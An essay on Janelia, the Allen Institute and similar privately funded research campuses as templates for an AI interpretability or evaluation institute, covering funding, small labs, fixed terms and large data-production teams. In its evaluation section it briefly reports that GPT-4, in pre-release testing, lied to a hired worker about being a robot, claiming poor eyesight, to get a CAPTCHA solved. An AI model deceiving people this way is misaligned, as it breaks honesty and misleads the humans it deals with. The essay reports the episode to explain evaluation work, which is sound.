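# Janelia, the Allen Institute and Arc Institute as models for a large AI interpretability or evaluation institute

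## What a privately funded research campus is

A privately funded research campus is a standalone scientific institute with its own staff and buildings, funded mainly by a private donor or an endowment (invested capital that yields an income) rather than by government grants. The United States has three prominent examples in biology. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), one of the country's largest medical charities, opened the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia in 2006. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, set up the Allen Institute in Seattle in 2003, and a group of technology donors launched the Arc Institute in Palo Alto, California, in 2021. According to *Key attributes of successful research institutes* (2023), research institutes in general exist to free scientists' time by sparing them most teaching and paying for their research internally. The three campuses went further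 than most because their founders thought ordinary university laboratories did certain kinds of work badly. Whether their design would suit a large institute that studies AI systems depends partly on what those kinds of work were.

### The ordinary university laboratory

Most academic biology happens in laboratories run by a single professor, the principal investigator, who applies to a funding agency for money for a particular project. In the United States, that agency is most often the National Institutes of Health. Other scientists in the field score the competing proposals. A grant lasts three to five years, and much of it pays the wages of doctoral students and postdocs (researchers in the few years between the doctorate and a permanent job), who do most of the experiments and then leave. Published papers largely determine who gets the next grant, who gets tenure (a permanent post) and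 which postdocs get laboratories of their own. The principal investigator has to write another proposal before the grant runs out.

This system spreads money over many independent people and trains the next generation as it goes. The founders of the campuses did not propose to abolish it. Gerald Rubin, the fruit fly geneticist who planned Janelia and became its first director, guessed in an interview with Ross Cagan, *Building genetic tools in Drosophila research* (2016), that his alternative was right for maybe 5% of scientists. He complained that the system leaves some work undone, above all building tools. He said that someone who wanted to build a new optical microscope could not get a job in a physics department, because physicists considered optics old and wanted string theorists, while biologists cared about the hypothesis and not the instrument used to test it.

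There is a further difficulty after the invention. A laboratory can publish a paper on a prototype dye or sensor, but it takes a good deal more engineering to turn the prototype into something that hundreds of other laboratories can use, and that engineering earns little academic credit. Rubin and O'Shea (2019), in *Looking back and looking forward at Janelia*, put the rarity of such work in universities down to the way careers and funding operate there. (Erin O'Shea was HHMI's president.)

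Engineering of this sort also needs people who stay. A staff scientist is a researcher or engineer in a long-term salaried post who does not run an independent laboratory. Universities employ some, but it is hard to promise anyone a career on a grant that ends in three years. Rubin and O'Shea point out that there are far too few professorships for the talented people in training, and that some of those people do not want a professor's administrative duties. They think staff scientists suit long, risky, collective projects better than students and postdocs do. That seems right, if only because students need results under their own names within a few years. Long-term posts need not be permanent, and no post at Janelia carries tenure.

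Rubin had faced the staffing problem himself. As a professor at Berkeley, he led a grant-funded project to sequence the fruit fly genome. Many of the younger scientists he recruited got bored or left for industry, and the project took up more and more of his time. He finished it in 2000 with the help of a company, Celera Genomics.

In Harvard Magazine's *The Janelia Experiment*, Rubin argued that some very hard problems in biology may need people from several disciplines to work together for 15 or 20 years, which no government grant covers. In his view, tenure committees make this worse because they have trouble judging someone whose main work was collaborative.

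Much of this diagnosis comes from one man, who has a campus to defend. He had worked in both universities and research institutes, but he offers no count of the tools that universities failed to build. In the early 1980s he and Allan Spradling found a way to insert genes into fruit flies with a mobile piece of DNA, which transformed fly genetics. They got it working in less than a year and did every experiment themselves because they thought the idea "nutty". They were then at the Carnegie Institution's embryology department, a small institute that does not grant tenure. The case favors small institutes over university departments, but it also shows that two people can sometimes build a very valuable tool in less than a year.

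### Bell Labs and the laboratory in Cambridge

According to Janelia, planning began in 1999 with a conversation between Rubin and Thomas Cech, who was about to become HHMI's president. The planners then looked for places that had avoided the limits of the grant system. "Every idea we have here, I can tell you who we stole it from," Rubin told Harvard Magazine. The main models were Bell Labs and the Medical Research Council Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, England.

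Bell Labs was the research and development arm of AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system as a regulated monopoly. It opened in 1925 and produced the transistor, early lasers, solar cells and the Unix operating system. According to *Memories* (Noll, 2015), a history by an engineer who worked there in the 1960s, it had over 14,000 employees in 1965 and over 24,000 in 1981. *What the Legendary Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation* (Gertner, 2026) puts its annual budget in the early 1980s at $2 billion, or roughly $7 billion in today's money. The research that people remember was a small part of this. By Noll's figures, about 6% of the staff belonged to the formal research area, which would be some 840 people in 1965, though the foreword to his book gives 10%. Research of all kinds took about 12% of the budget. Nearly everyone else developed equipment and systems, mostly for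 the telephone network.

Mervin Kelly, who rose from young manager to president of Bell Labs, had money to hire brilliant scientists during the Depression, when most universities and companies did not. He gave them the broad mission of improving communications and let them decide how to pursue it. *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money* (Riordan, 2010) traces the transistor to this arrangement. William Shockley's group had tried to build a semiconductor amplifier and failed. Shockley asked John Bardeen, who arrived in 1946, to find out why. Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped at the surface of the material were blocking the electric field. He and Walter Brattain were then free to study that surface as basic physics, and in November 1947 they stumbled on the effect that let them invent the transistor.

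Gertner gives more weight to AT&T's ownership of a manufacturer, Western Electric, that could make a new device in quantity, and a telephone network that could use it. When Morris Tanenbaum got a silicon transistor to work in March 1955, he wrote in his notebook that it "should be a cinch to make". A charity's campus has no factory or telephone network, so if Gertner is right, the planners could copy the scientists' working conditions but not what mattered most.

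The Cambridge laboratory was much smaller. It began in 1947 as a research unit with two members, Max Perutz and John Kendrew, who were trying to use X-rays to work out the structure of proteins. Francis Crick and James Watson soon joined them. According to Janelia's *Models of Inspiration*, the laboratory never had more than 250 scientists and support staff, yet its discoveries between 1950 and 1980 won Nobel Prizes on eight occasions.

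In *The Medical Research Council Laboratory of molecular biology* (1997), Perutz describes how he persuaded the Medical Research Council, the British government's funder of medical science, to make him chairman of the laboratory's small governing board instead of its director. The board met rarely and never directed the research, so Perutz could go on doing experiments, and he thought that seeing the chairman at the bench raised morale. He also cared a great deal about equipment. An engineer the unit had hired early on designed an X-ray tube with a beam ten times stronger than any on sale, and Perutz credits this tube and precision cameras from America with making the first protein structures possible. When the laboratory got its own building in 1962, he gave it large workshops, shared instruments and a canteen.

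*Building for the future* (Pelham, 2013), written when Pelham was director of the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, reports that the laboratory received over 80% of its funding from the Medical Research Council, five years at a time, and that individual groups had no rigid budgets. The Council reviewed the laboratory as a whole, so every scientist had a selfish reason to want their colleagues to do well. The basic arrangement still stands, according to the laboratory's *About the Laboratory of Molecular Biology*.

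HHMI's planners drew six principles from these two places: small research groups, group leaders who still do experiments, internal funding (research money from the institute's own budget), excellent support facilities, limited tenure, and a high value on originality, creativity and collegiality. The first four depend on one another. Internal funding frees leaders from writing grants, which gives them time for experiments, and leaders who do experiments cannot supervise twenty people. A small group cannot own an electron microscope or employ a machinist, so the institute has to provide shared facilities, which are central services open to every group. Rubin also cited sociological research in favor of small groups. People have meaningful dealings with only about 20 others, he said, so members of a group of 20 will never talk to the group next door.

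Limited tenure fits the two models less well, although Harvard Magazine reports that both had high turnover. Pelham mentions that the Cambridge laboratory considered Greg Winter for tenure in the mid-1980s, before his work on antibodies changed medicine. He also says that Venki Ramakrishnan, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on the ribosome, moved there from the United States for its long-term support and relative security. Less famous places that the planners also studied gave better evidence that good scientists will work without tenure. Janelia says that most group leaders at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory leave after a five-year term and a four-year renewal. Carnegie's embryology department and Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York also do without tenure, though outside sources supplied half of Carnegie's money and about 80% of Cold Spring Harbor's. HHMI therefore combined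 funding like Cambridge's with contracts like those at the other institutes.

The planners started from two very successful laboratories and asked what they had in common. This method cannot show which of the common features caused the success, because it leaves out laboratories that also had small groups and good canteens but discovered little. The people who ran the Cambridge laboratory were themselves doubtful about recipes. Perutz recalled a Soviet delegation who wanted to know how he had planned his unit and were disappointed to learn that it had grown haphazardly. Pelham thought its culture was much easier to maintain than to create. Rubin at least knew he was taking a gamble, and the abstract of Rubin (2006), *Janelia Farm*, calls the campus an ongoing experiment in "social engineering".

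### Patrons

Both models could support long-term research because of who funded them, and in neither case was the main funder a private donor. Riordan writes that a few pennies of every dollar Americans spent on toll calls supported research and development at Bell Labs and Western Electric. Callers had no other phone company to switch to. The breakup of AT&T in 1984 ended this arrangement, and managers then found it increasingly hard to justify research that might not pay off within several years. But Noll, who examined the figures for the National Science Foundation a few years later, found that funding and staff had held up through the breakup. The long shrinking that Gertner describes came afterwards.

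In Cambridge, British taxpayers funded the work through officials who were willing to wait. Perutz singles out Harold Himsworth, who headed the Medical Research Council from 1949 to 1968 and backed the work through many years with few results. A private donor, the Rockefeller Foundation, also helped, though its record was mixed. It rescued Perutz when his money ran out after Hitler annexed Austria, paid for the precision cameras, and supported the research until the mid-1960s. But towards the end of the war its officers decided that the university should pay his salary. The university was slow to do so and Perutz lost his job, which is why he needed the Medical Research Council.

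A private donor can't rely on captive customers, as a telephone monopoly can, or on taxes, as a government can. HHMI had a $16 billion endowment when Janelia opened, which is about as secure as charitable funding gets. Other institutes depend on a donor's pledge to give money in the future, and some of the newest money for AI safety depends on AI companies' share prices.

### Interpretability and evaluation

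The AI institute would work on interpretability, evaluation, or both. Interpretability is research into what happens inside a trained AI model and why it produces its outputs. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, contains billions of numbers that no engineer chose individually, so even its makers cannot simply read off how it works. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a second neural network to sort the internal activity of one of the company's Claude models into millions of patterns. One pattern appeared when the model processed text about the Golden Gate Bridge or pictures of it. When the researchers forced that pattern to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

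Evaluation means testing an AI model to measure its abilities, dangers or behavior. In an early example, in the months before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, testers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, checked whether the model could gather resources, copy itself to other computers and avoid shutdown. They preliminarily concluded that it was ineffective at this. In one exercise, though, the model messaged a worker on an odd-jobs website to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had poor eyesight.

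The auxiliary network and the battery of tests are tools that other researchers could use if somebody made them reliable and kept them up to date. To that extent, interpretability and evaluation resemble the biology that Rubin had in mind. But unlike fruit flies, the most capable AI models mostly belong to companies, which decide what outsiders may do with them.

Anyone who founds such an institute has to settle who does the work (trainees who will soon leave, staff scientists, or some mixture), who pays and what would make them stop, who decides what to study, how soon to expect results, and whom to train. Scientists chose what to study in Cambridge, and at Bell Labs they chose within the company's mission, but an institute that had promised to test every important new model would have much less choice. Results could take decades at both places. Perutz began his X-ray work on haemoglobin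 in 1937, and the first rough structure of any protein, Kendrew's myoglobin, came twenty years later. Engineers at Bell Labs conceived of a cellular telephone network in the late 1940s, and technicians began testing one in Chicago in the late 1970s. The Cambridge laboratory also trained scientists. It started in its new building with about thirty employed scientists and roughly as many students, postdocs and visitors, and Rubin took his doctorate there.

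A privately funded research campus also has to decide what to release. The federal government let AT&T keep its monopoly on condition that it shared Bell Labs patents or licensed them for a modest fee. Butler (2010) noted in *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money*, a reply to Riordan, that AT&T could still be slow to use the inventions itself. The decision is harder for an institute that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, because a published result may itself help someone do harm.

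## Janelia Research Campus: small labs on fixed terms

Before it built Janelia, HHMI mainly funded scientists at universities and research institutes around the United States. It employed these scientists, called HHMI investigators, and let them choose their own research. In 2001 it had about 300 of them. Rubin and O'Shea write that the alternative to building a campus was to add 60 more.

The two options probably cost about the same. Harvard Magazine put the investigator program at $470 million a year, or about $1.5 million per scientist. At that rate, Janelia's annual budget of $80 million would have paid for roughly 50 more investigators. The buildings cost another $500 million. Rubin told the magazine that this money could have funded "another dozen people", which sounds far too low unless he meant the income from it. At 4% a year, $500 million yields $20 million, enough for about a dozen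 investigators. Together, these make up roughly the 60 investigators that HHMI gave up.

HHMI's leaders thought they already had enough investigators and wanted to try something different, according to *HHMI's Janelia Farm Sets Scientific Focus*, a 2004 news report in C&EN. Rubin told Harvard Magazine that his "nightmare failure scenario" was to hear somebody remark, 20 years later, that HHMI had created another Whitehead or Salk Institute. He admired both independent biology institutes, but HHMI already had investigators at each. To justify its existence, Janelia had to do good science that nobody else would have done in the same period, a standard that Rubin and O'Shea call the "deletion test".

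### Culture before subject

HHMI decided how people would work at Janelia before it decided what they would work on. The original mission statement did not specify a field, only that teams of biologists and tool-builders would work together to solve important biomedical problems that needed new technology. In 2004, a year after construction began, Rubin ran workshops where researchers discussed the opportunities and obstacles in their fields. HHMI then picked two areas that it thought had too little support for their promise: how circuits of neurons process information, and new imaging methods, along with the software to analyze the images.

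The architect, Rafael Viñoly, therefore had to design laboratories without knowing who would use them. Harvard Magazine reported that only the posts carrying electricity and gas were fixed, so scientists could rearrange the desks and benches around them. A tractor trailer could fit into the main hall, in case a future project needed a very large machine.

This order is unusual. An institute founded to cure a disease or study an organ can't easily give up its subject, but Janelia's founders had committed to a way of working, so much later its managers could drop a field and still claim to be running the same institute.

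They also set out to reward things that universities tend to ignore. C&EN reported that Janelia's own reviewers would judge scientists on qualities such as collegiality and potential rather than on how many papers they published. Rubin and O'Shea say that managers explicitly credit contributions to other people's projects when hiring, reviewing performance and allocating resources.

The location also served this purpose. The campus is 55 kilometers up the Potomac River from Washington, and Rubin and O'Shea list its separation from academic life as a feature of the design. They admit that isolation has drawbacks, which conferences and a visitor program are supposed to reduce. By 2019 HHMI housed more than a quarter of the people who worked on the campus, and the on-site child care had no waiting list, which helped early career scientists with small children find time for experiments.

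### Very small labs

When Janelia opened in 2006, it had two kinds of lab head. Weir reported in *Janelia Farm staffing up* that group leaders initially got six years and could have up to six people in their labs, while fellows got five years and up to two people. Janelia planned for 24 group leaders and 20 fellows, and it picked its first seven group leaders from more than 300 applicants.

By 2019, according to Rubin and O'Shea, Janelia had 41 labs with 190 people working in them, or fewer than five per lab, not counting the leader. Half were postdocs, 40% were scientific staff, and 10% were PhD students, who took their degrees from partner universities. A scientist starting a first lab had money for only two people. Janelia's advertisement for group leaders to start in 2026 also offered two paid scientists for the first five years, and four for the next five, so a new lab today is smaller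 than the ones group leaders could build in 2006.

Rubin and O'Shea believe that a leader with two people at Janelia is equivalent to a group of five at a university. They offer no measurement, but the claim is plausible because the leader also works at the bench, and shared-facility staff design and build instruments, write software, breed genetically altered animals, grow cells, and run the electron microscopes.

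Small size also pushes labs to cooperate. A group of three whose problem needs a new microscope, a new dye and new software has to talk to other labs. This works only if the other labs care about the same problem, which is one reason HHMI chose just two areas.

Janelia's scientists collaborate with outside organizations, but Janelia does not accept government grants. The rule keeps government agencies from influencing what its scientists study. It also puts lab leaders who leave at a disadvantage, because universities look for evidence that a job candidate can win grants, and Janelia's lab leaders have had no chance to win any.

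Small labs are only part of the campus. In 2019 Janelia had more than 350 scientists, so well over 100 must have worked outside its 41 labs, in shared facilities and project teams. Nearly all of those scientists were staff scientists. Rubin and O'Shea report that three-quarters of the people involved in research who earned six-figure salaries did not lead a group.

### Terms, reviews and the way out

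Nobody at Janelia has tenure, so the rules for leaving matter as much as the rules for hiring. Under the 2019 terms, a new group leader got five years and then a review. Those who passed got five more years and a larger group. Toward the end of the ten years, they could compete for what Rubin and O'Shea call a "transfer ticket". Winners would move to another institution as HHMI investigators, still funded by HHMI. Those who didn't win would get two years of transitional funding, worth about $1.5 million.

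Senior group leaders were to make up about a third of the leaders in each research area. They had seven-year terms that Janelia could renew once. They could also compete for the ticket, and those who didn't win it got roughly three years of their budget. In return, HHMI expected senior leaders to help recruit and mentor the junior ones.

With fixed terms alone, HHMI would have to let some very good scientists go if it wanted to stop working on a subject. The ticket lets it decide separately whether a scientist is good and whether Janelia should continue in that scientist's field. The ticket also reduces the risk of spending years on a collaboration in which credit is hard to divide. But Janelia can offer it only because HHMI already runs a national program for funding scientists at other institutions.

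Rubin thought this arrangement expressed trust better than tenure does. He told Harvard Magazine that he wanted people who craved a million dollars a year in research funding and the faith it implied, rather than "a salary for life". His argument is persuasive as long as the funding continues.

### How one project team worked: GCaMP

Some of Janelia's most widely used products came from a different kind of group. One example is GCaMP, an engineered protein that glows more brightly when it binds calcium. Calcium flows into a neuron when it fires, so a scientist who gives neurons the gene for GCaMP can watch them fire under a microscope. Researchers in Japan published the first version in 2001, five years before Janelia opened. Improving such a sensor is slow and repetitive because someone has to make many slightly altered proteins and measure each one.

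Janelia's small labs were good at getting tools like this to work for the first time, because the people who built the tools sat near the people who needed them. But Rubin and O'Shea concede that the labs often could not scale the work up. A leader with a handful of people cannot spare two of them to test proteins for several years, and the testing would earn a postdoc as little credit at Janelia as at a university.

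HHMI responded by creating project teams, which take a tool or dataset that a lab has shown to be possible and make it reliable enough for everyone. A project scientist runs each team, with advice from group leaders and senior managers, much as a founder runs a small biotechnology company. Almost everyone on a team is scientific staff. The GENIE team, which makes the GCaMP sensors for neuroscientists, consists largely of specialists in protein engineering and rapid, large-scale testing, whom a university neuroscience lab would have little reason to hire.

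By 2019, the three papers that reported the sensors had been cited more than 3,600 times. Addgene, a non-profit that stores pieces of DNA and mails them to scientists, had sent out more than 4,800 copies of the GCaMP DNA that Janelia's researchers had deposited. These numbers show that demand was high, but not how many labs placed the orders, since one lab can order several copies, or what the labs discovered. They also don't show how quickly someone else would have improved GCaMP without GENIE, which is the question in the deletion test.

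Janelia distributed other tools in similar numbers. By 2019, over 900 laboratories had received its fluorescent dyes, and 1,500 had received its fly strains for switching on genes in chosen cells. These figures cover tools from across the campus, including individual labs, so project teams don't account for all of Janelia's influence, though Rubin and O'Shea say the teams had "disproportionate impact".

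They say they created the teams after finding that small labs could not do the work. According to Janelia's page on its project teams, however, planners at the 2004 workshops, two years before any lab opened, already imagined two or three "1,000 person-year" projects, each with up to 100 people working for up to ten years. The first teams started in 2008 with research on the fruit fly. Both accounts may be true, since planners can expect to need large teams and still be surprised by how soon they need them. But the history matters to anyone who wants to copy Janelia, because the plan included large teams as well as small labs from the start.

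The actual teams were far smaller than planned. The same page lists about 60 staff on five projects, or 12 people each. At that rate, a ten-year project uses 120 person-years, about an eighth of what the planners had in mind. The fly team still produced large-scale work. Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* presents one of the latest results, a map of all the neurons in a male fly's brain and nerve cord and the millions of connections between them.

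### What the founders say they learned

The fullest assessment of all this is Rubin and O'Shea's, from 2019. Rubin was still running Janelia at the time, and O'Shea was, and still is, president of HHMI, the charity that funds it. They published in *eLife*, a journal that HHMI had helped to found, and declared that interest. They admit several failures, and I would trust those parts most, since nobody forced them to volunteer anything. I put less weight on their judgment that Janelia passes the deletion test, because they say only that they are "confident" of it.

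They also do not report how many group leaders passed their reviews, how many won a transfer ticket, or where the rest went. That information is needed to judge whether the exit rules work.

They say that Janelia did not need tenure to recruit excellent scientists, and that many recruits gave up tenure elsewhere to come. This is good evidence that some excellent scientists will accept fixed terms, but little evidence of how many chose not to apply. Rubin thought the model suited perhaps 5% of scientists. Janelia also hired people with little or no postdoctoral training, who made up 20% of its leaders by 2019. Many of them did well, but such people rarely put themselves forward, so managers had to seek them out.

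Rubin and O'Shea also found that they could seldom change how scientists preferred to work after hiring them. Those who liked to run a large group and guard their own results kept those preferences. Rubin and O'Shea concluded that an institute has to describe its culture plainly to candidates and hire only those who actively want it.

They admit that unless managers push back, there is a "slow, steady drift" in the culture toward that of an ordinary research institute, where people protect successful programs and document their own achievements instead of taking risks together. Rubin was already worried in 2016, when he asked in Janelia's tenth-anniversary article how its scientists could get out of their "comfort zone".

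Fixed terms probably cause some of this drift. Nearly everyone at Janelia will need a job elsewhere, and university hiring committees look for papers that list the candidate first or last. Rubin and O'Shea recognize the conflict and offer the transfer ticket and the exit money as a partial remedy. Tenure would weaken the incentive to collect individual credit, but it would also let researchers stay in their comfort zone for 30 years.

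### The 15-year limit

By October 2018 HHMI had decided to counter the drift by putting a time limit on subjects as well as people. Each research area would get 15 years and then close. If the work succeeded, other funders would take an interest and university labs could carry it on. If it failed, Rubin and O'Shea thought, "perhaps we should concede defeat". They argued that nobody can tell at the time when Janelia's involvement stops being worthwhile, so it was better to set the end date in advance. They chose a 15-year limit after watching the original two areas develop for 12 years.

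The plan was to run three areas at once and replace one every five years, which would increase the number of group leaders from about 45 to 60. HHMI formed the first area, Mechanistic Cognitive Neuroscience, in 2019 out of Janelia's existing neuroscience labs to study how the brain makes thinking and flexible behavior possible. It chose the next by open competition, and Janelia (2020) announced the winner, 4D Cellular Physiology, which is the study of how cells are built and how they interact inside living tissue. Janelia (2022) named the program's head and first group leaders that June, ahead of a September launch. The launch came almost four years after the competition opened in October 2018.

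Janelia lists "Molecular Tools and Imaging" and "Computation and Theory" as core areas, which adapt to new needs but are exempt from closing dates. This makes sense because a better microscope is useful whatever the research subject.

HHMI expected to choose a third area in 2024 or 2025, but had not added one to the existing two by June 2026. In 2024 it announced AI@HHMI, a $500 million, ten-year program to put AI systems into every stage of research, with Janelia at its center. That averages $50 million a year, more than a third of the $130 million annual operating budget given in an undated Janelia flyer. Not all of it goes to the campus. The projects that HHMI described in 2026 include one to design new sensors at Janelia and another in which two HHMI investigators use AI to identify molecules in microscope images.

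### The fish

In June 2026 Janelia's leaders abandoned the 15-year plan for both Mechanistic Cognitive Neuroscience and 4D Cellular Physiology. McMurray (2026), in *Janelia sunsets rodent work, launches transparent fish project*, reported that both areas would close and that Janelia would phase out research on rodents. Six to eight rodent labs have to wind down. Their leaders have about three years to finish their work and find new posts, and each gets an additional $1 million in transition funding. Janelia offered other labs the chance to switch to the new work.

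The new work centers on *Danionella*, a tiny fish that stays transparent as an adult and lacks the top part of its skull, so scientists may be able to watch its whole brain at once while it behaves. Texas Public Radio's *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?* (2026) reported that Janelia would triple its space for fish to 6,000 square feet, and that its leaders expect the number of scientists working on *Danionella* to rise from about 10 to 100 or more. A hundred people over ten years would make 1,000 person-years, the size of project that the planners imagined in 2004 but never staffed.

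The other half of the plan is AI. Janelia will build an "AI-in-the-loop" tool meant to help scientists think of hypotheses, design experiments and interpret results. Nelson Spruston, now Janelia's executive director, told McMurray that Janelia wants to find out whether AI can "sharpen the thinking of human scientists". He also thinks nobody could handle the data from whole-brain imaging without AI. The labs that study fruit flies and young zebrafish will test the technology, and Spruston said it was too early to know whether those programs would close as well. HHMI's AI program now influences the choice of animals as well as the computing budget, though it would be too much to say that it caused the closures.

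Rubin, now Janelia's head of biology, gave a different reason. He said the two programs supported "first-rate" investigators but did not meet the standard of "if they weren't doing it at Janelia, it wouldn't happen". This is the same deletion test, applied almost exactly 20 years after he described his nightmare. By his account, both areas had come to resemble what good scientists do elsewhere, including the one that had come out of the open competition meant to find something unusual.

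If Rubin is right, the closures show managers pushing back against drift, as he and O'Shea had said they must. But the 15-year rule rested on the claim that nobody can tell in real time when an area has run its course, and in 2026 the leadership decided that it could tell, after seven years in one case and less than four in the other. The rule had always required scientists to leave on schedule, but it did not stop HHMI from closing an area early.

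Two scientists who have to leave told McMurray they felt betrayed. Both asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. "All promises of long-term stability have been broken," said one, a group leader in Mechanistic Cognitive Neuroscience. The group leader had spent four or five years setting up experiments, which was "not enough to turn it into legible papers". They now had to compete for ordinary jobs without a long publication list or any record of outside grants. The other scientist, from 4D Cellular Physiology, no longer trusted HHMI because it could change its mind at any moment.

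The group leader has identified a real weakness in the design, though both people have an obvious grievance and three years is a reasonable time in which to publish something. Janelia told its scientists not to worry about papers and barred them from outside grants. These policies are generous to someone who will stay for ten years and has a fair chance of a transfer ticket, but they harm someone who has to leave early without the papers and grants that other employers want. The more an institute shields its scientists from the need to publish and win grants, the more it owes them when it makes them leave.

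Scientists at other institutions disagreed about Janelia's choice of fish. Philippe Mourrain of Stanford, who works with *Danionella*, said the move "makes sense" because so many neuroscientists already study mice. Kenneth Miller of Columbia, who had not heard of the animal, called the move bold and thought Janelia had picked the right system for learning how a nervous system produces behavior. Nick Steinmetz of the University of Washington was appalled that HHMI would put so much money into a "niche topic of uncertain value" while other neuroscientists were struggling for funds.

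Steinmetz's objection is fair, but Janelia's founders would probably have taken part of it as praise. They set out to support work that other funders would consider too risky, and circuit neuroscience and imaging were neglected fields when they chose them in 2004. Their good record with those two choices is some reason to give them the benefit of the doubt on a third, but a weaker one than it seems, because the same leadership also chose the two areas it is now closing.

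## The Allen Institute: large teams that build shared data

HHMI decided how people would work at Janelia before it looked for subjects, whereas Paul Allen began with a product. He chose to make an atlas showing where in the mouse brain each gene is active, then hired people who could make it. He and his scientific advisers had been planning the atlas for two years by the time the Allen Institute announced his $100 million of "seed money" in September 2003. One adviser, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, said that Allen had asked the experts how a fairly small genome can build a complex brain. Nearly every cell in an animal carries the same genes but uses only some of them, so a map of where each gene is active seemed a sensible place to start.

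The first plan was for a network of universities, in which a laboratory in Texas would do the experiments and a center in California would analyze the data. Allan Jones, who had managed projects at the drug company Merck, joined in April 2003 to coordinate it. According to Xconomy's *Allan Jones, the Force Behind Paul Allen's Vision for Brain Science* (2012), Paul Allen dropped the idea about a month later because he thought it would be too hard to combine work from several sites. Jones remembered him asking for "something brick-and-mortar here in Seattle".

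The team then had to move the Texas laboratory's methods to Seattle on a three-year deadline. It started with four employees, all on three-year contracts, in a small rented laboratory. In a 2018 history of the Allen Institute, Jones said he had not been sure there would be an institute after the first project.

None of the original researchers was a neuroscientist. Most came from genomics, where the Human Genome Project had just shown what a large coordinated effort could do. Ed Lein, the first neuroscientist, joined in 2004. Jones recalled that people in the field saw "a bit of arrogance" in this. Press coverage at the time was more favorable, and Choi reported in *Scientists welcome billionaire's brain project* that the map was "badly needed".

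Mark Boguski, the founding director, left within a year, and Jones took over running the project. Jones told Xconomy that Boguski was "a big thinker, but the implementation piece was a challenge". Boguski may remember it differently, but a project with a fixed product and deadline probably needed a production manager more than a visionary.

### The atlas as a production line

When a cell uses a gene, it copies the gene into RNA. To find the copies, a biologist makes a matching strand of RNA, called a probe, attaches a chemical tag to it, and washes it over a thin slice of brain. The probe sticks to the copies, and other chemicals then stain the tag blue. Biologists call this in situ hybridization. In 2003 many laboratories did it for one or two genes at a time, but the atlas needed it for about 20,000.

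The institute took a robotic version of the technique from Gregor Eichele, who had developed it at Baylor College of Medicine in Texas and the Max Planck Institute in Germany, and built a facility around it. The Allen Institute for Brain Science's *In Situ Hybridization Data Production* (2011) describes the process. Staff drew up the list of genes from public databases. For each gene, they used software to find a stretch unlike other genes, so that the probe would not stick to the wrong RNA. They made the probes in plastic plates with 96 wells, checked their length, and threw out any that were too short.

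The mice were standardized, like the chemistry. All were 56-day-old males of one inbred strain from one supplier, and staff rejected any that weighed less than 18.8 grams or more than 26.4. They froze each brain in a chamber marked with a grid, so that every brain lay at nearly the same angle, and cut it into slices 0.025 millimeters thick. They assigned the slices in rotation to eight sets, so that each set sampled the whole brain at intervals of 0.2 millimeters. They usually tested six sets for gene activity and treated the other two with an ordinary stain that shows the anatomy.

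An outside analysis, *Assessing the replicability of spatial gene expression using atlas data*, counted 26,078 sets of gene images covering 19,942 genes and estimated that the atlas required at least roughly 3,260 mice. That estimate assumes that all eight sets from each mouse were used for genes. With the usual six, the atlas required more than 4,300 mice.

Robots pipetted the probe and a long series of other solutions onto the slides in a run of about 23 hours. At full capacity the laboratory could process 1,000 slides a day, holding 4,000 slices. The first microscopes took 15 to 20 minutes to photograph each slide, so a full day's output would have kept at least eleven of them busy around the clock. Drug Discovery News reported that the whole atlas used more than a quarter of a million slides, or about 250 days' work at full capacity. Much of the three years must have gone into building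 the line and running it below capacity.

Quality control started well before anyone inspected an image. Staff tracked samples and chemicals by barcode. Written procedures covered everything from mixing solutions to animal care, and nobody could change one without a review and a trial. Every robot run included two control slides, one with a probe for a gene whose pattern was well known and one with no probe. If either looked wrong, the whole run failed. Trained staff then inspected every image for focus, bubbles and debris, and data analysts made a final check before release.

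The analysts sometimes checked images against the published literature. This is a reasonable way to catch a mislabeled gene, but it could also have removed some correct results that contradicted earlier papers. The institute also tightened its rules for designing probes during the project, so it treated the first and last genes slightly differently.

The public schedule allowed about five years for the atlas, with the first data due in early 2004, but the team worked to a three-year deadline. Xconomy reports that the first 10 percent was due in late 2004, when the team had 25 to 30 people. The team met its own deadline, finishing in 2006 at a cost of $41 million. The institute's history says the team had grown to about 65 by then, while Drug Discovery News reported more than 80. The 2003 announcement had also promised to map the brain's circuitry, which the institute did in later projects,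 so the atlas came in ahead of the public schedule partly because it was narrower than the one first described.

Anyone could use the atlas online for free. This was not the rule from the start, and Jones recalled a good deal of argument about when and how to let outsiders see the data. By the official launch, the site was getting more than 250 visitors a day, many of them from large drug companies. By 2016 free release was a policy. Koch (2016), in *Big Science, Team Science & Open Science to Understand Mouse Cortex*, stated that all data became public as soon as they passed quality control, with no commercial restrictions. (Christof Koch was then president of the brain science institute.)

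The atlas produced at least one finding that required a complete survey. It showed that the brain uses about 80 percent of genes, not the 60 to 70 percent scientists had believed. Very few genes were active in only one region, which makes it harder to design a drug that targets a gene and acts on just one part of the brain.

David Anderson, a Caltech biologist, said that a student used to spend years "prospecting" before getting to a scientific question, and that the institute had now done the prospecting. "This is not the kind of work that individual research labs should be doing," he added. Anderson was not a neutral judge, since he sat on the institute's scientific advisory board, but he was also an HHMI investigator who ran an individual lab himself.

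### Managed teams

In *Big Science, Team Science, and Open Science for Neuroscience* (2016), Koch and Jones compared their organization, the Allen Institute, to a large physics project, in which big teams produce "complete, accurate and permanent resources", and contrasted it with institutions built around principal investigators. In a passage that GeekWire quoted, they wrote that one professor working with a student and a postdoc "will not tame the vast beast that is the genome and the brain".

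At the time, the brain science institute had 310 staff and a budget of $75 million, or about $240,000 per person. They worked on what Koch called "a handful" of large projects. Janelia had a similar number of scientists but divided many of them among small labs.

The division of labor is clearest in the Allen Brain Observatory, a later project that records neurons in awake mice while the mice look at pictures and films. In *Sharing Neurophysiology Data from the Allen Brain Observatory*, de Vries, Siegle and Koch (2022) thank separate teams for breeding the genetically altered mice, caring for the animals, operating on and training them, running the microscopes, running the electrical probes, engineering the equipment, managing the computers and managing the program. A scientist in this system can't suddenly change what the mice are shown, because the next team expects the same kind of data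 as before.

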